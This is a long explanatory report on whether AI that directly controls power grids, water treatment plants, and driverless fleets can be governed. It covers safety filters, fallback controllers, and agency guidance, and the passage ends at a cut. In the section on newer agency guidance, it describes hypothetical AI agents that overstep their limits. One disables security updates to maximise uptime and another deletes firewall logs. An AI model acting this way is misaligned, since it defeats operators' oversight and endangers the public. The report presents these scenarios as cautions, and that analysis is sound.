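# Governing AI that directly controls power grids, water systems and city services

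## What it means for AI to control a grid, a water system or a city service

Electricity grids, water networks and city traffic run on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves, breakers and traffic signals. Engineers have automated much of this work for decades with fixed rules. Utilities later added machine learning, software that learns from data instead of following written rules, and for years used it mainly to predict demand or spot failing equipment. Some now give AI direct control, meaning that its output changes physical equipment without a person approving each action. Switzerland's grid operator, South Korea's state water company and driverless taxi companies all use AI this way.

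AI control appeals to operators because it can save money and respond faster. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reported that US utilities saved $20 million by using AI to optimise dispatch (the choice of which power plants run and how hard) and up to $100,000 an hour through better forecasting. Operators at the Korean company K-water used to need more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the incoming water. The company's AI recalculates every few minutes, and Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, put the saving in electricity, chemicals and maintenance at about $6.8 million a year.

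A wrong command from an AI controller can black out a district or send badly treated water to taps, and the people affected cannot switch to another grid or water system. Engineers, regulators and AI researchers disagree about whether anyone can govern these risks. They differ on whether a utility can foresee failures, enforce limits on the controller, say who is responsible for harm, and put people back in charge during an emergency.

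### One command, from sensor to pump

Water treatment is a case where an AI's command is easy to trace. Treatment plants clear cloudy river water by adding a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together and sink. At K-water's plants, sensors measure the temperature, acidity, cloudiness (turbidity) and electrical conductivity of the incoming water. They send the readings to the plant's SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software operators use to monitor and control equipment. A machine-learning model then sorts the water into one of ten types, such as normal, highly turbid or full of algae, and a model built for that type predicts the right dose. The software sends the dose to the injection equipment, and the sensors measure the result. According to Shin, the analysis repeats every one to five minutes. Operators used to set the dose by running a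 laboratory test, checking a reference table and adjusting the equipment by hand.

Every control loop has a sensor that measures, a controller that computes a response, and an actuator, here the dosing pump, that carries it out. AI replaces only the controller. A fouled turbidity sensor would mislead either a learned controller or a human operator, but the operator might also look at the water.

Engineers use the Purdue model to sort such equipment into layers, from machinery at the bottom to office computers at the top. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies give examples of AI at each level in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They also urge utilities to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. The third column below adds where the parts of a typical dosing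 loop would sit.

| Level | What sits there | In a dosing loop | AI uses listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Turbidity sensor, dosing pump | Source of training data |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers, each running one device or process | Controller that holds the pump at the ordered rate | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
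| 2: local supervision | SCADA and operators' screens | Display of dose and water quality | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives and production management | Store of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Chemical purchasing | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of exported data |

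According to CISA, machine learning typically works at Levels 0 to 3 and large language models at Levels 4 and 5. Almost every use in the table sends information upward, to a person or a record. Direct control needs a path back down to the equipment, which K-water's software has. The level at which a program runs is therefore a poor guide to its power over equipment, which depends on whether its output reaches an actuator and who can stop it on the way. AI can also arrive inside purchased equipment. Vendors' devices already include models that predict grid frequency, and CISA expects "intelligent devices" that can modify control.

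### How long each system leaves for a decision

A transmission grid stores no electricity, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. The grid's frequency, which in Europe should be 50 hertz, falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises in the opposite case. A large deviation can damage equipment, trigger automatic power plant shutdowns and cause a widespread blackout. *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland*, by the country's transmission operator, Swissgrid, lists the defences in order of speed. The spinning mass of conventional generators slows any change in the first instants. Primary reserves, plants that react automatically to the frequency they measure, reach full output within 30 seconds. Secondary reserves follow a signal that Swissgrid sends every second and replace the primary reserves within about five minutes. Tertiary reserves, which operators have traditionally activated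 by hand, take over if the imbalance lasts longer than 15 minutes. Trading between producers and suppliers handles slower adjustments, from years to about an hour before delivery. Protective relays act faster than all of these, opening breakers within tens of milliseconds of a short circuit, too quickly for a person to intervene.

Grid operators also plan for breakdowns. The N-1 rule requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single major component, such as a line, a transformer or a power plant. A grid can break this rule while still supplying every customer, because the rule concerns what the next failure would do. Swissgrid uses similar reasoning to size its tertiary reserves, with the outage of the largest plant as its reference case. The operator that serves 15 US states and Manitoba evaluates on the order of 10,000 possible losses, called contingencies, according to Brookhaven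 National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality*.

When reserves can't cover the losses, the last resort is load shedding, deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Relays can do this automatically when frequency drops below a threshold, and operators can order rotating cuts. Either way, somebody has to choose which districts lose power first, which means weighing the effects on residents as well as the grid's technical needs.

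Water systems give operators more time to respond than power grids do, because tanks store water. Pumps lift treated water to reservoirs, and the network needs enough pressure to reach upper floors and keep dirty groundwater out of the pipes, but not so much that the pipes burst. Operators plan pumping over hours. K-water's energy software forecasts demand, works out the minimum pressure that each reservoir needs and looks for the combination of pumps that supplies it with the least electricity. Operators have only minutes to correct chemical dosing, and a pump that stops suddenly or a valve that closes too fast can send a damaging pressure surge down a main in seconds.

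Sharing water among users is slower still, and more contested. Canal managers open and close gates over hours and days to divide a limited flow among farms, towns and factories, so whoever sets the gates decides between competing claims. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) describes a small example of this problem at a fjord on the Danish west coast. High water damages homes there, low water harms wildlife, and fish need an open gate to migrate. The researchers trained a gate controller on a simulation of the fjord and wrote these interests as requirements. One forbids using the gates when the water levels on the two sides differ by a metre or more. Another keeps at least one gate open for fish as long as possible when the levels are within ten centimetres of each other. Because weather forecasts are reliable only for the near future, the method is online, meaning that it replans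 as conditions change.

Traffic systems operate on several timescales. At a junction, a controller in a roadside cabinet steps through the signal phases, and a separate device typically forces the lights to flash within about a second if conflicting directions show green together. A timing plan that engineers revise over months or years sets the length of each green, or detectors in the road let the controller extend a phase by a few seconds. A driverless car's software has to detect a pedestrian and start braking within a fraction of a second, while the fleet's dispatch software works over minutes, choosing where empty cars wait and which streets they avoid. CISA counts systems that automate the flow of vehicle traffic as operational technology, alongside dams and wastewater plants, because their errors can injure people.

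### Four levels of authority

Automation is not new. A controller that starts a pump when a tank falls below a set level acts without anyone's approval, and so do a grid's primary reserves. An engineer can read the rule behind such a device, predict its output for any input and find the faulty line after an accident. A learned controller has no such line to read, because its behaviour comes from training on data or simulation. Calling a system "automated" therefore doesn't show whether its controller is learned. For example, Norway's grid operator, Statnett, introduced automated balancing in spring 2025 and presents it as a change to the power system alongside new market rules, but that description is not evidence that it uses a learned controller.

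AI has the least authority when it only forecasts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which manages 90 per cent of the electric load in Texas, listed two current uses of machine learning: a tool that forecasts battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, and a detector for unusual movements in market prices. Neither operates equipment, and a bad forecast can do harm only after a person or a conventional program acts on it.

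When AI is used for advice, the software proposes an action and a person accepts or rejects it. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation by the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US energy laboratory, describes a language model that reads many control-room alarms and offers the operator a short list of actions: restart a failed data link, run a new calculation of power flows, or change the output of generators. The operator answers yes or no to each. This arrangement is called a human in the loop because a person must approve each action. In 2025, California's grid operator began piloting a language-model product for managing outages, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). The vendor, OATI, says in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the operator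 keeps final authority.

Under direct control within set bounds, the software acts without approval but only within a narrow range. For example, it may only set a chemical dose or order reserve power. Google gave this kind of authority to the system that cools its data centres. People are then "on the loop", meaning that they can interrupt the system as it acts. Moving from advice to direct control can require only a small engineering change. Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"* described a Korean company in 2024 whose software had suggested settings to wastewater operators and would from then on apply them itself.

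A language-model agent, which uses a large language model to plan steps and carries them out through software tools, would have open-ended control. An agent with access to a control room's software could reroute flows, silence an alarm or rewrite a local controller's program, in any order, so nobody can list all its possible actions in advance, whereas a dosing model can only output a dose. CISA also points out that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A successful test is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave later than it would be for a fixed program.

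### What AI runs today

The clearest case of AI control on a grid is in Switzerland. Swissgrid owns no power plants, so it balances the system by activating offers from plants, storage operators and large consumers. In May 2024 it introduced a tool called the Optimizer that advised operators on which offers to take. Operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time, and Swissgrid (2026) recounts that interns came into the control centre to raise the usage rate. In April 2025 the company switched the tool to autopilot. The episode suggests one reason why advisory systems turn into controlling ones, which is that operators in a busy control room have little attention to spare for advice.

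The autopilot forecasts the coming imbalance, selects the most economical offers of tertiary energy and activates them without anyone's approval. A single offer can be as large as 100 megawatts. A plant receives its order at least two and a half minutes before it must start changing output and then has ten minutes to reach the full amount. The faster secondary reserve stays available for critical situations, according to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*. Operators keep an overview and regularly check the results. Swissgrid (2026) reported in a January press release that activations of secondary energy fell by 22 per cent between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. It credits the AI with part of the fall, but solar forecasts also improved over that time, so the figure does not isolate the AI's contribution.

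In water treatment, K-water's AI has broader authority. It covers eight processes, and according to Shin it sets the opening of inlet valves, the doses of coagulant, chlorine and ozone, the speed of the mixing paddles, and the schedules for removing sludge and running filters. The company finished a pilot at its Hwaseong plant in 2022 and then extended the system to 43 plants. Most of this information comes from K-water, which is selling the technology abroad, but outsiders who have visited agree on the main point. The American Water Works Association, a professional body, describes AI at Hwaseong managing the inlet valves, dosing, filtration and energy use. Notes published by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government record minimal human involvement in setting chemical doses at a plant that still has 25 employees, working in four-person teams over two shifts.

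Direct AI control is well documented for water treatment but only partly for pumping. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* lists switching pumps on and off among the AI's tasks, but it says the energy management system "suggests" operating plans.

Automated systems are confirmed only to advise on how water is shared among users. Egypt has built a digital twin, a simulation updated with live measurements, of the Ismailia Canal, which feeds 32 branch canals, 119 drinking-water stations and 20 industrial sites. The Water Network reports that the irrigation ministry uses the data to track withdrawals and to develop distribution schedules based on demand and priorities. This influences who gets water, perhaps considerably, but it is different from software moving the gates. The Danish gate controller would move them, but the evidence for it comes from a simulation.

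Driverless taxis are the city service that AI controls most directly. Waymo's cars, which carry passengers in San Francisco and other US cities, steer, brake and choose their routes with nobody at the wheel. Remote staff can give guidance when the software cannot resolve a situation, but they do not approve each manoeuvre. The limits on the cars are mostly about where and when they can drive, such as within a service area, on certain roads and in certain weather. A fleet is also a single system spread across a city, which became clear when cars stopped in San Francisco's streets during a power cut in December 2025.

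AI control of traffic signals is at an earlier stage. Google's Green Light project studies driving patterns and recommends new signal timings, and city engineers decide whether to adopt them. Systems that retime lights by themselves have existed since the 1970s, but the established ones follow procedures that engineers wrote. The only role confirmed here for a learned system in running public signals is therefore to give advice.

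Utilities' public disclosures about language-model agents mostly describe plans. Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025) reports that K-water agreed with OpenAI in October 2025 to develop language models for the water sector and frameworks for autonomous plant operation. The National Laboratory of the Rockies says its next step is to fully automate coordination between its language model and a digital twin. Water Online (2026) found that most such tools for purchasing and contracts at water utilities do not act on their own, even though a mistake in this office work would cost money and not affect water pressure.

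### What "governed" means, and four tests for it

The results that utilities publish are averages, such as 22 per cent fewer activations or 4 per cent less chemical, and a good average can hide the events that matter most. A controller that acts every one to five minutes makes between about 105,000 and 526,000 decisions a year. If one in 10,000 is badly wrong, the controller is 99.99 per cent accurate but still makes between about 11 and 53 bad decisions a year. Most would do little harm if they were scattered singly, because the next cycle would correct them. But a learned controller's errors tend to cluster, because they follow from distribution shift, a change that makes operating conditions differ from those in training. If a storm causes a bad decision, the next cycle may not correct it, because the storm is still going on.

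Infrastructure engineers already judge machinery by what happens when it fails. Under the N-1 rule, a grid must be able to withstand the loss of its largest plant at any moment, however well it has run over the past year. Calling an AI controller "governed" similarly means that the arrangement around it limits the harm and keeps someone answerable when the controller is wrong. Four tests break that claim into parts, and an imaginary dosing controller at a town's water plant can illustrate them.

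Failures are foreseeable if the deployer (the utility or city using the system) can list, before switching it on, how it is likely to fail, under which conditions and how badly. For example, engineers at a water plant that meets this criterion know from testing that the controller underdoses when turbidity exceeds anything in its training data, and later incidents mostly match their list. A plant does not meet the criterion if its tests covered only ordinary weather and the staff discover the other failures during the first big flood.

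The second test, enforceable limits, starts from a safety envelope, the set of physical states, such as voltages, flows and levels, that the system must never leave. The test requires something outside the learned controller to keep the system within that envelope. One candidate is a safety filter, a simple, separately checked program that blocks or corrects any command that could take the system out of its envelope. The filter has to work even when the controller is badly mistaken or an intruder has tampered with it. A limit that exists only as a penalty during training, or as a written instruction to an agent, fails the test because it holds only while the model behaves as intended. A filter also fails if it checks each chemical dose separately but lets a day of permitted doses add up to unsafe water.

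If people in the town fall ill, assigned responsibility means that law or contract has already settled who must explain what happened, pay for the harm and correct the fault, and that this party has the records and the power to do so. The plant does not meet this standard if the utility blames the developer, the developer blames the sensor data, and the operator on shift is penalized for a dose that nobody asked them to approve. Naming a responsible party is not enough if that party cannot reconstruct why the controller acted as it did, or cannot pay for the damage.

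Workable intervention under stress means that people can notice a failure while it is still unfolding, take the AI controller out of the loop and keep the service running, either by hand or with a fallback controller. A fallback controller is a conventional controller that takes over when the AI is switched off, fails or reaches a limit. The physics of the system determines how long people have to act. Fifteen minutes may be enough for an alert operator on a grid, but 30 seconds is not, so faster failures require a fallback that starts without human action. To pass, the intervention has to work in realistic conditions, which means at night, with the usual number of staff, some sensors dead and other sites in trouble at the same time. A stop button that worked in a daytime demonstration fails if pressing it in a storm leaves two people to run eight processes they have not operated by hand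 for years.

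## The view that AI can act freely inside limits set by engineers

Some control engineers and operations researchers (specialists in the mathematics of running complex operations) think a utility can pass these four tests without trusting its AI controller. They would instead trust simpler equipment and software around the controller to keep its mistakes from doing serious harm.

### The controller as an untrusted component

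Supporters of this view point out that protective relays and primary reserves already act without anyone's approval, and that a grid could not survive without them. Engineers accept this because they wrote and tested the rules and can predict the result. The dispute is therefore about which other controllers may act without approval.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that splits control between a primary controller, which pursues performance goals such as low cost or high speed, and a safety filter, which works the same way however the primary controller reached its decision. Engineers can therefore verify the filter once and keep it when they retrain the primary controller, and verification gets no harder as that controller grows more complex. The design suits neural networks, which are often too complex for engineers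 to prove safe directly.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the idea with a case in which a person was the unreliable part. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic collision-avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to detect that the aircraft was about to crash and did not need to assess the pilot.

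According to this argument, a learned controller can replace the pilot and be treated as one more component that may fail at any moment. Grid engineers can plan for a bad command from an AI the same way they plan for losing a power plant under the N-1 rule.

The engineers who make this case attach conditions to it. Hobbs and colleagues say that the filter supplements confidence in the primary controller rather than replacing it, and that its guarantees no longer hold if the real system differs too much from the model they are based on. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls machines, a filter also needs fresh measurements, an answer before the control deadline and a workable alternative to the command it blocks. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) write in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that existing designs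 tend to be too cautious and can in principle still let a violation through. An overcautious filter costs money because the backup controller runs the plant when the AI could have done so safely.

### Assured autonomy on a power grid

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, take a similar approach to AI in supply chains, transport, hospitals and power grids. They argue that an AI system needs more structure around it as it gains authority, and call this the autonomy paradox. When AI only forecasts, operations researchers use the forecasts to work out a plan, and a person decides whether to follow it. Under partial autonomy, the AI proposes an action, and a conventional program checks it against hard limits and, if necessary, corrects it or reverts to a cautious policy. Under full autonomy, operations researchers write the rules of the whole system, including what each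 controller may do and when it must hand over control.

Dai and colleagues think the power grid comes closer to this model than any other sector. Its operators already work within fixed physical limits, and planners go beyond the N-1 rule with N-1-1 studies, in which they simulate one loss, apply the prescribed corrections and then simulate another loss. Dai and colleagues envisage AI taking over dispatch, reserve management and emergency corrections at machine speed.

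Its main claim about grids is that faster control requires rules that are "deterministic, certifiable, and constraint-preserving by construction". A deterministic controller gives the same command whenever it receives the same inputs, so engineers can replay a failure and trace its cause. This matters more as control speeds up, because an operator can question a strange recommendation before acting on it but has no time to question a command that takes effect within a second. Engineers therefore have to do their checking beforehand. Language models fit this requirement badly because they have built-in randomness. Dai and colleagues would use them on a grid mainly to explain the system's behaviour and let people talk to it. They also concede that determinism does not make a controller safe, since a controller with a wrong rule will quickly repeat the same error.

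The paper would also select controllers by their worst case. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over conditions like those in the data. Dai and colleagues instead imagine an adversary who picks, from a set of plausible changes such as extreme weather or several linked outages, the one that hurts the controller most. The designer then looks for the controller that does best against that adversary:

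min over θ of max over P of E[C(θ, x)]

Here θ is the controller, x is the conditions it meets, C is the resulting loss, and P is the probability distribution that the adversary chooses for x. The result depends on how widely the designer draws the set of plausible changes. If the set is too narrow, it omits a storm that causes a blackout, and if it is too wide, the utility pays for reserves it will never use.

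Dai and colleagues disagree with a pure version of the untrusted-controller argument. They think filtering an AI's output is brittle and want engineers to build physical limits into the AI itself, whereas Hobbs and colleagues design the outer mechanism to work with any controller. Dai's paper is also conceptual, and its design for power grids is untested. Supporters have to look to smaller systems for evidence that such designs work in practice.

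### Google's cooling controller and its successors

Google's data centres provided an early and influential example. Servers produce heat, and the pumps, fans and chillers that remove it use a lot of electricity. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to operators. The operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, as Swissgrid's staff later did with the Optimizer. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the successor, which applied its settings directly in several data centres.

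Every five minutes, the software collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded low-confidence options and chose the remaining one that would use the least energy within safety limits defined by the operators. It then sent the commands from the cloud to the data centre, where a local control system outside the AI's software checked them again against its own limits.

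Operators could leave AI mode at any time, which returned the plant to its conventional rules. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system automatically transferred control away from it, gradually enough to avoid a sudden change in cooling. Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which gave up some of the possible savings.

The improvement in energy efficiency grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. Google measured it against the data centres' own past performance, so the figure may include the effect of other changes. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40 per cent reduction from its 2016 advisory system because the claim lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

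Researchers at DeepMind and Google then tried a similar algorithm in buildings where demand varies more. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used it to control chillers at a university campus and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, they alternated daily between the learned controller and a conventional one, then compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, probably because equipment already running near its maximum left few options for adjustment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes these trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

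In the same trials, engineers could guarantee that the controller would stay within some limits but not others. Luo and colleagues set 59 limits on the controller's commands, and the software enforced them by discarding any command that broke one. Another 24 limits applied to conditions in the plant afterwards, such as temperatures and flow rates. The software could only predict whether a command would break these limits, and the researchers found it impossible to guarantee that none would be broken. The learned controller and the conventional one both broke some of the 24, at similar rates, partly because the limits were too tight.

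The limits were hard to write down. Building managers could recognise a violation when they saw one, but they struggled to list every limit in advance, and some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted command. This is a problem for the view that engineers can make AI safe by setting limits. A safety envelope consists of physical states, so it is more like the 24 predicted limits than the 59 guaranteed ones.

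Data centres at two technology companies provide longer records. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a learned controller that began setting the airflow in one group of data centres in 2021. Engineers trained it in a physics-based simulator because learning by trial and error on real servers could have overheated them. On average, fans used 20 per cent less energy and the data centres used 4 per cent less water, while temperatures stayed within specification. Meta has since begun extending the system to its other data centres.

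*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a learned controller that ran for more than 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The site's operator let the researchers control four of the 11 cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. The controller improved energy efficiency by 14 to 21 per cent, with no recorded safety violations. The efficiency figure included the electricity used by the cooling units but not by the chillers that supply them with cold water. The controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, so it may have shifted some of the electricity use to the chillers.

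The clean safety record is encouraging, but it is little evidence about rare events because 2,000 hours is less than three months. It is also better evidence about the controller than about any barrier around it, because Zhan and colleagues wrote the temperature limits into training as penalties, which would not pass the test of enforceable limits. In their small test room, which had a stricter temperature limit, two other learned controllers saved energy but let the air get too warm.

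Reported savings from this kind of work are often high. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on field trials of advanced heating and cooling control, covering both learned controllers and ones that plan with a model of the building. They judged that 71 per cent of the trials used methods that may give unreliable estimates. The remaining trials cut costs by an average of 13 per cent in commercial buildings and 16 per cent in homes. Only 13 of the 104 papers reported or discussed what the systems cost to install and run.

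A common mistake is to test a control system in a few rooms and ignore its effect on the rest of the building. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulated a cold spell in which better control appeared to save $1.83 on heating part of a building. But heat leaked into that part from the other rooms, which then cost $1.21 more to heat, so the building saved only $0.62. A utility that wants to justify AI control by its savings needs to measure the whole system, which is harder on a grid than in a building.

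### The risk of keeping AI out

Supporters also argue that refusing AI is itself risky, because grids with a lot of wind and solar power change too fast for people to run by hand. Most wind and solar plants provide much less inertia than conventional generators, so grid operators are buying faster automatic responses to compensate. *GridPilot* (2026) lists services with response times from 30 seconds down to 700 milliseconds, the fastest being in the Nordic countries.

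Dai and colleagues describe how automation changes the work of grid experts. Optimisation software used to recommend adjustments that operators carried out. As renewables and fast devices at the edge of the grid multiply, control becomes automatic, and the experts write the rules that controllers must follow, such as how much reserve to hold and how to respond to a change in frequency. *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026) goes further and calls adaptive, intelligent control essential for a reliable grid. Its researchers trained a controller that responds to a fault by changing how easily individual lines carry current. They tested it only on a simplified model of the UK grid and have not fully validated it with existing dispatch systems.

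The need for speed is a reason to automate control, but not necessarily to use machine learning. A battery can respond in less than a second by following a fixed rule that links its output to the grid's frequency. The case for machine learning rests more on complexity, because weather shifts power flows across thousands of devices and engineers may not be able to write a good rule for every pattern. That problem arises mostly over minutes and hours, the timescale on which Swissgrid's autopilot works.

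A recent blackout, apparently the one in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, shows the difference between the two timescales. According to *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (2026), the grid lost about 15 gigawatts of generation within five seconds, and more than 50 million people were affected. A controller that acts every five minutes, as Google's did, would probably not have issued any commands in that time. It could have helped only beforehand, by leaving the grid with enough reserve and voltage support. The paper recommends that engineers write the software to put security before cost whenever a failure threatens. The risk of refusing AI therefore depends on how well conventional automation can do this preparatory work, which a simulation on a simplified grid cannot establish.

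### A cooling plant can stop and a grid cannot

Limits that keep AI safe in a data centre may not do so on a power grid, which lacks the same safe fallbacks. If a cooling controller misbehaves, operators can run the fans and chillers harder than necessary, which wastes electricity but protects the servers. In the worst case, they can shut the servers down and move the work elsewhere. On a grid, too much generation is dangerous as well as too little, and a shutdown is the disaster operators are trying to prevent.

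Supporters can reply that only the AI, not the grid, has to be able to stop safely. When Google's operators exited AI mode, the cooling continued under conventional rules. An F-16 also cannot stop in mid-air, and its safety system worked by taking over the controls.

For grids, Dai and colleagues propose a series of fallbacks that engineers design in advance. A breach of a hard limit would narrow the AI's range of actions, and repeated breaches would switch it to a more cautious policy. If the risk stayed high, a person would have to approve the system's actions before it took them. The grid would move from cautious changes in power plant output to automatic protection and, as a last resort, controlled load shedding. This harms the customers who lose power, but a planned cut is far smaller than a collapse of the grid.

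Swissgrid's autopilot fits this reply well because the secondary reserve can compensate for its bad choices and operators could go back to selecting offers themselves.

The case for relying on a fallback controller is weaker when the AI has wider authority, because the controller takes over the grid in whatever condition the AI left it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. A grid whose AI has used up the reserves could be in a similar position while every voltage and flow still looks normal. Engineers would have to set limits that trigger the fallback controller early enough for it to recover the grid, even in conditions they may not have foreseen. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, found that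 work on AI agents for power systems still lacks safety guarantees for conditions that differ from the training data, and makes little use of monitoring while the agents run.

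## The view that AI may advise but people must act

Government cyber agencies, grid reliability bodies and some AI policy experts accept AI that forecasts, raises alarms and recommends settings, but they want a person to decide before equipment moves. They would not rely on engineers' limits alone, because a limit covers only dangers that somebody anticipated. An operator who receives a strange recommendation can call the next plant, go and look at the water, or wait.

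The soft form of this view is that utilities should keep AI control to a minimum, and the hard form is that AI control should be forbidden altogether. The soft form rests mainly on the unreliability of today's AI, so its supporters could relax it as the technology improves. Some of the reasons for the hard form would also apply to a much more capable system.

### The guidance from nine cyber agencies

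The fullest statement of the soft form of this view is the guidance that CISA and eight other agencies issued in December 2025. The nine agencies, from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, advise utilities to "limit" active control of equipment by AI without a human in the loop. They stop short of a ban, and utilities are free to ignore the advice.

The agencies cite safety and latency as reasons for the limit. Latency is the delay between a measurement and the command that follows. An AI model may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment, and the agencies note that running it in the cloud can add delay. Supporters of AI control also cite speed, but they compare AI with a human operator. An AI can be much faster than an operator and still slower than a conventional controller mounted beside the pump.

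Supporters of this view also urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them. At a water plant, for example, the effects of adding too little coagulant may not appear until the water has passed through the settling tanks, which can take hours. A controller that acts every few minutes could repeat its mistake dozens of times before then. This is an argument for having a person approve each action ("in the loop") rather than only supervise the system ("on the loop"), since a supervisor can interrupt only what they have noticed.

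The agencies are stricter about language models. They write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can fabricate plausible but false answers or data. Safety here means physical safety, so the warning seems to cover a language model that sets chlorine doses. The warning refers to "AI such as LLMs", so it is unclear whether it also covers smaller learned controllers like K-water's.

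The agencies say that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and they treat AI as one of the tools people use to keep a plant safe. A utility that accepts this principle cannot blame an accident on its software, but the principle does not settle which company or employee would be legally responsible.

For AI that only advises, the agencies suggest putting its recommendations through the procedure a utility already uses to approve equipment changes. Where AI updates the control logic, they want points at which a person must step in. A safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the state of the plant could trigger this. Between those points the AI acts alone, so the guidance allows some direct control. The agencies also want utilities to decide in advance how poor the AI's output must become before the plant returns to conventional automation, and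 to negotiate with vendors for the power to disable AI features.

The agencies recommend favoring designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI without giving it standing access to the control network, which would make it hard for the AI to go beyond advising. If the link physically carries data in one direction only, the AI has no way to send a command, even if it misbehaves or someone has tampered with it. A one-way link meets the test of enforceable limits more simply than a safety filter does. But it gives up all the expected benefits of direct control, and it cannot stop an operator from entering a bad number that the AI recommended.

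The agencies' two worked examples leave out the difficult cases. Both concern software that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. In one, the software should detect a generator failure 30 days ahead, and the agencies list replacing equipment too early as the risk. A person has weeks to consider such a warning, so the example is of little help to a utility deciding whether someone must approve a new chemical dose every few minutes.

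Newer guidance is stricter about language-model agents. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access to critical systems. They describe an agent that is told to maximise a computer system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. In another scenario, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Both examples come from office computing, but the agencies also wrote for operators of critical infrastructure. An agent told to save electricity in a water network could similarly let the reservoirs run low before a fire.

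The same agencies want a person to approve any action "where the cost of error is high". Cybersecurity Dive reported that such actions include resetting systems and deleting critical records. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave similar advice on using agents for cyber defence, and suggested that organisations begin with lower-risk uses before giving an agent more autonomy. On that reading, organisations can loosen the restriction as they gain experience.

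### Grid operators and the final say

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grids of the US and Canada, similarly argued in a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations that the operator should have the final say. The paper is not a binding standard, though NERC's standards do specify which organisations may issue operating instructions.

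Later material from NERC's network takes a similar view. Texas RE, the regional body that oversees compliance with NERC's standards in most of Texas, hosted a talk in March 2026 by its data specialist Faruk Dziho. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Dziho (2026) called AI a tool, not a replacement for engineers or operators, and advised that people review its recommendations. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes a May 2026 NERC guideline on a different problem, communicating with large electricity users, such as data centres, and controlling their rapid changes in demand.

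Grid operators who use AI only to advise hope to respond faster while keeping people in control. ERCOT, for example, expects machine-learning recommendations to help its staff make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments.

Giving people the final say protects against an AI's bad recommendations, but it does less when the AI fails to make one. Dziho's talk included a small demonstration of this. Dziho trained a model to mark which connection points in a local distribution network were at risk of abnormal voltage, and reported its results for 45 of them. The model flagged 18 points, 16 of them correctly. An operator who reviewed the flags could have caught the two false alarms. But 21 points were at risk, and the five that the model missed would not have appeared on the operator's list.

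Dziho presented the model as a proof of concept. It was based on a single snapshot of the network with artificial voltage thresholds, so its error rate is weak evidence of how working tools perform. But any advisory system can fail in the same way. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety-related information when the AI misses it. A utility that wants its operators to really make the final decision therefore has to keep alarms and measurements that do not pass through the AI.

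### A proposed red line

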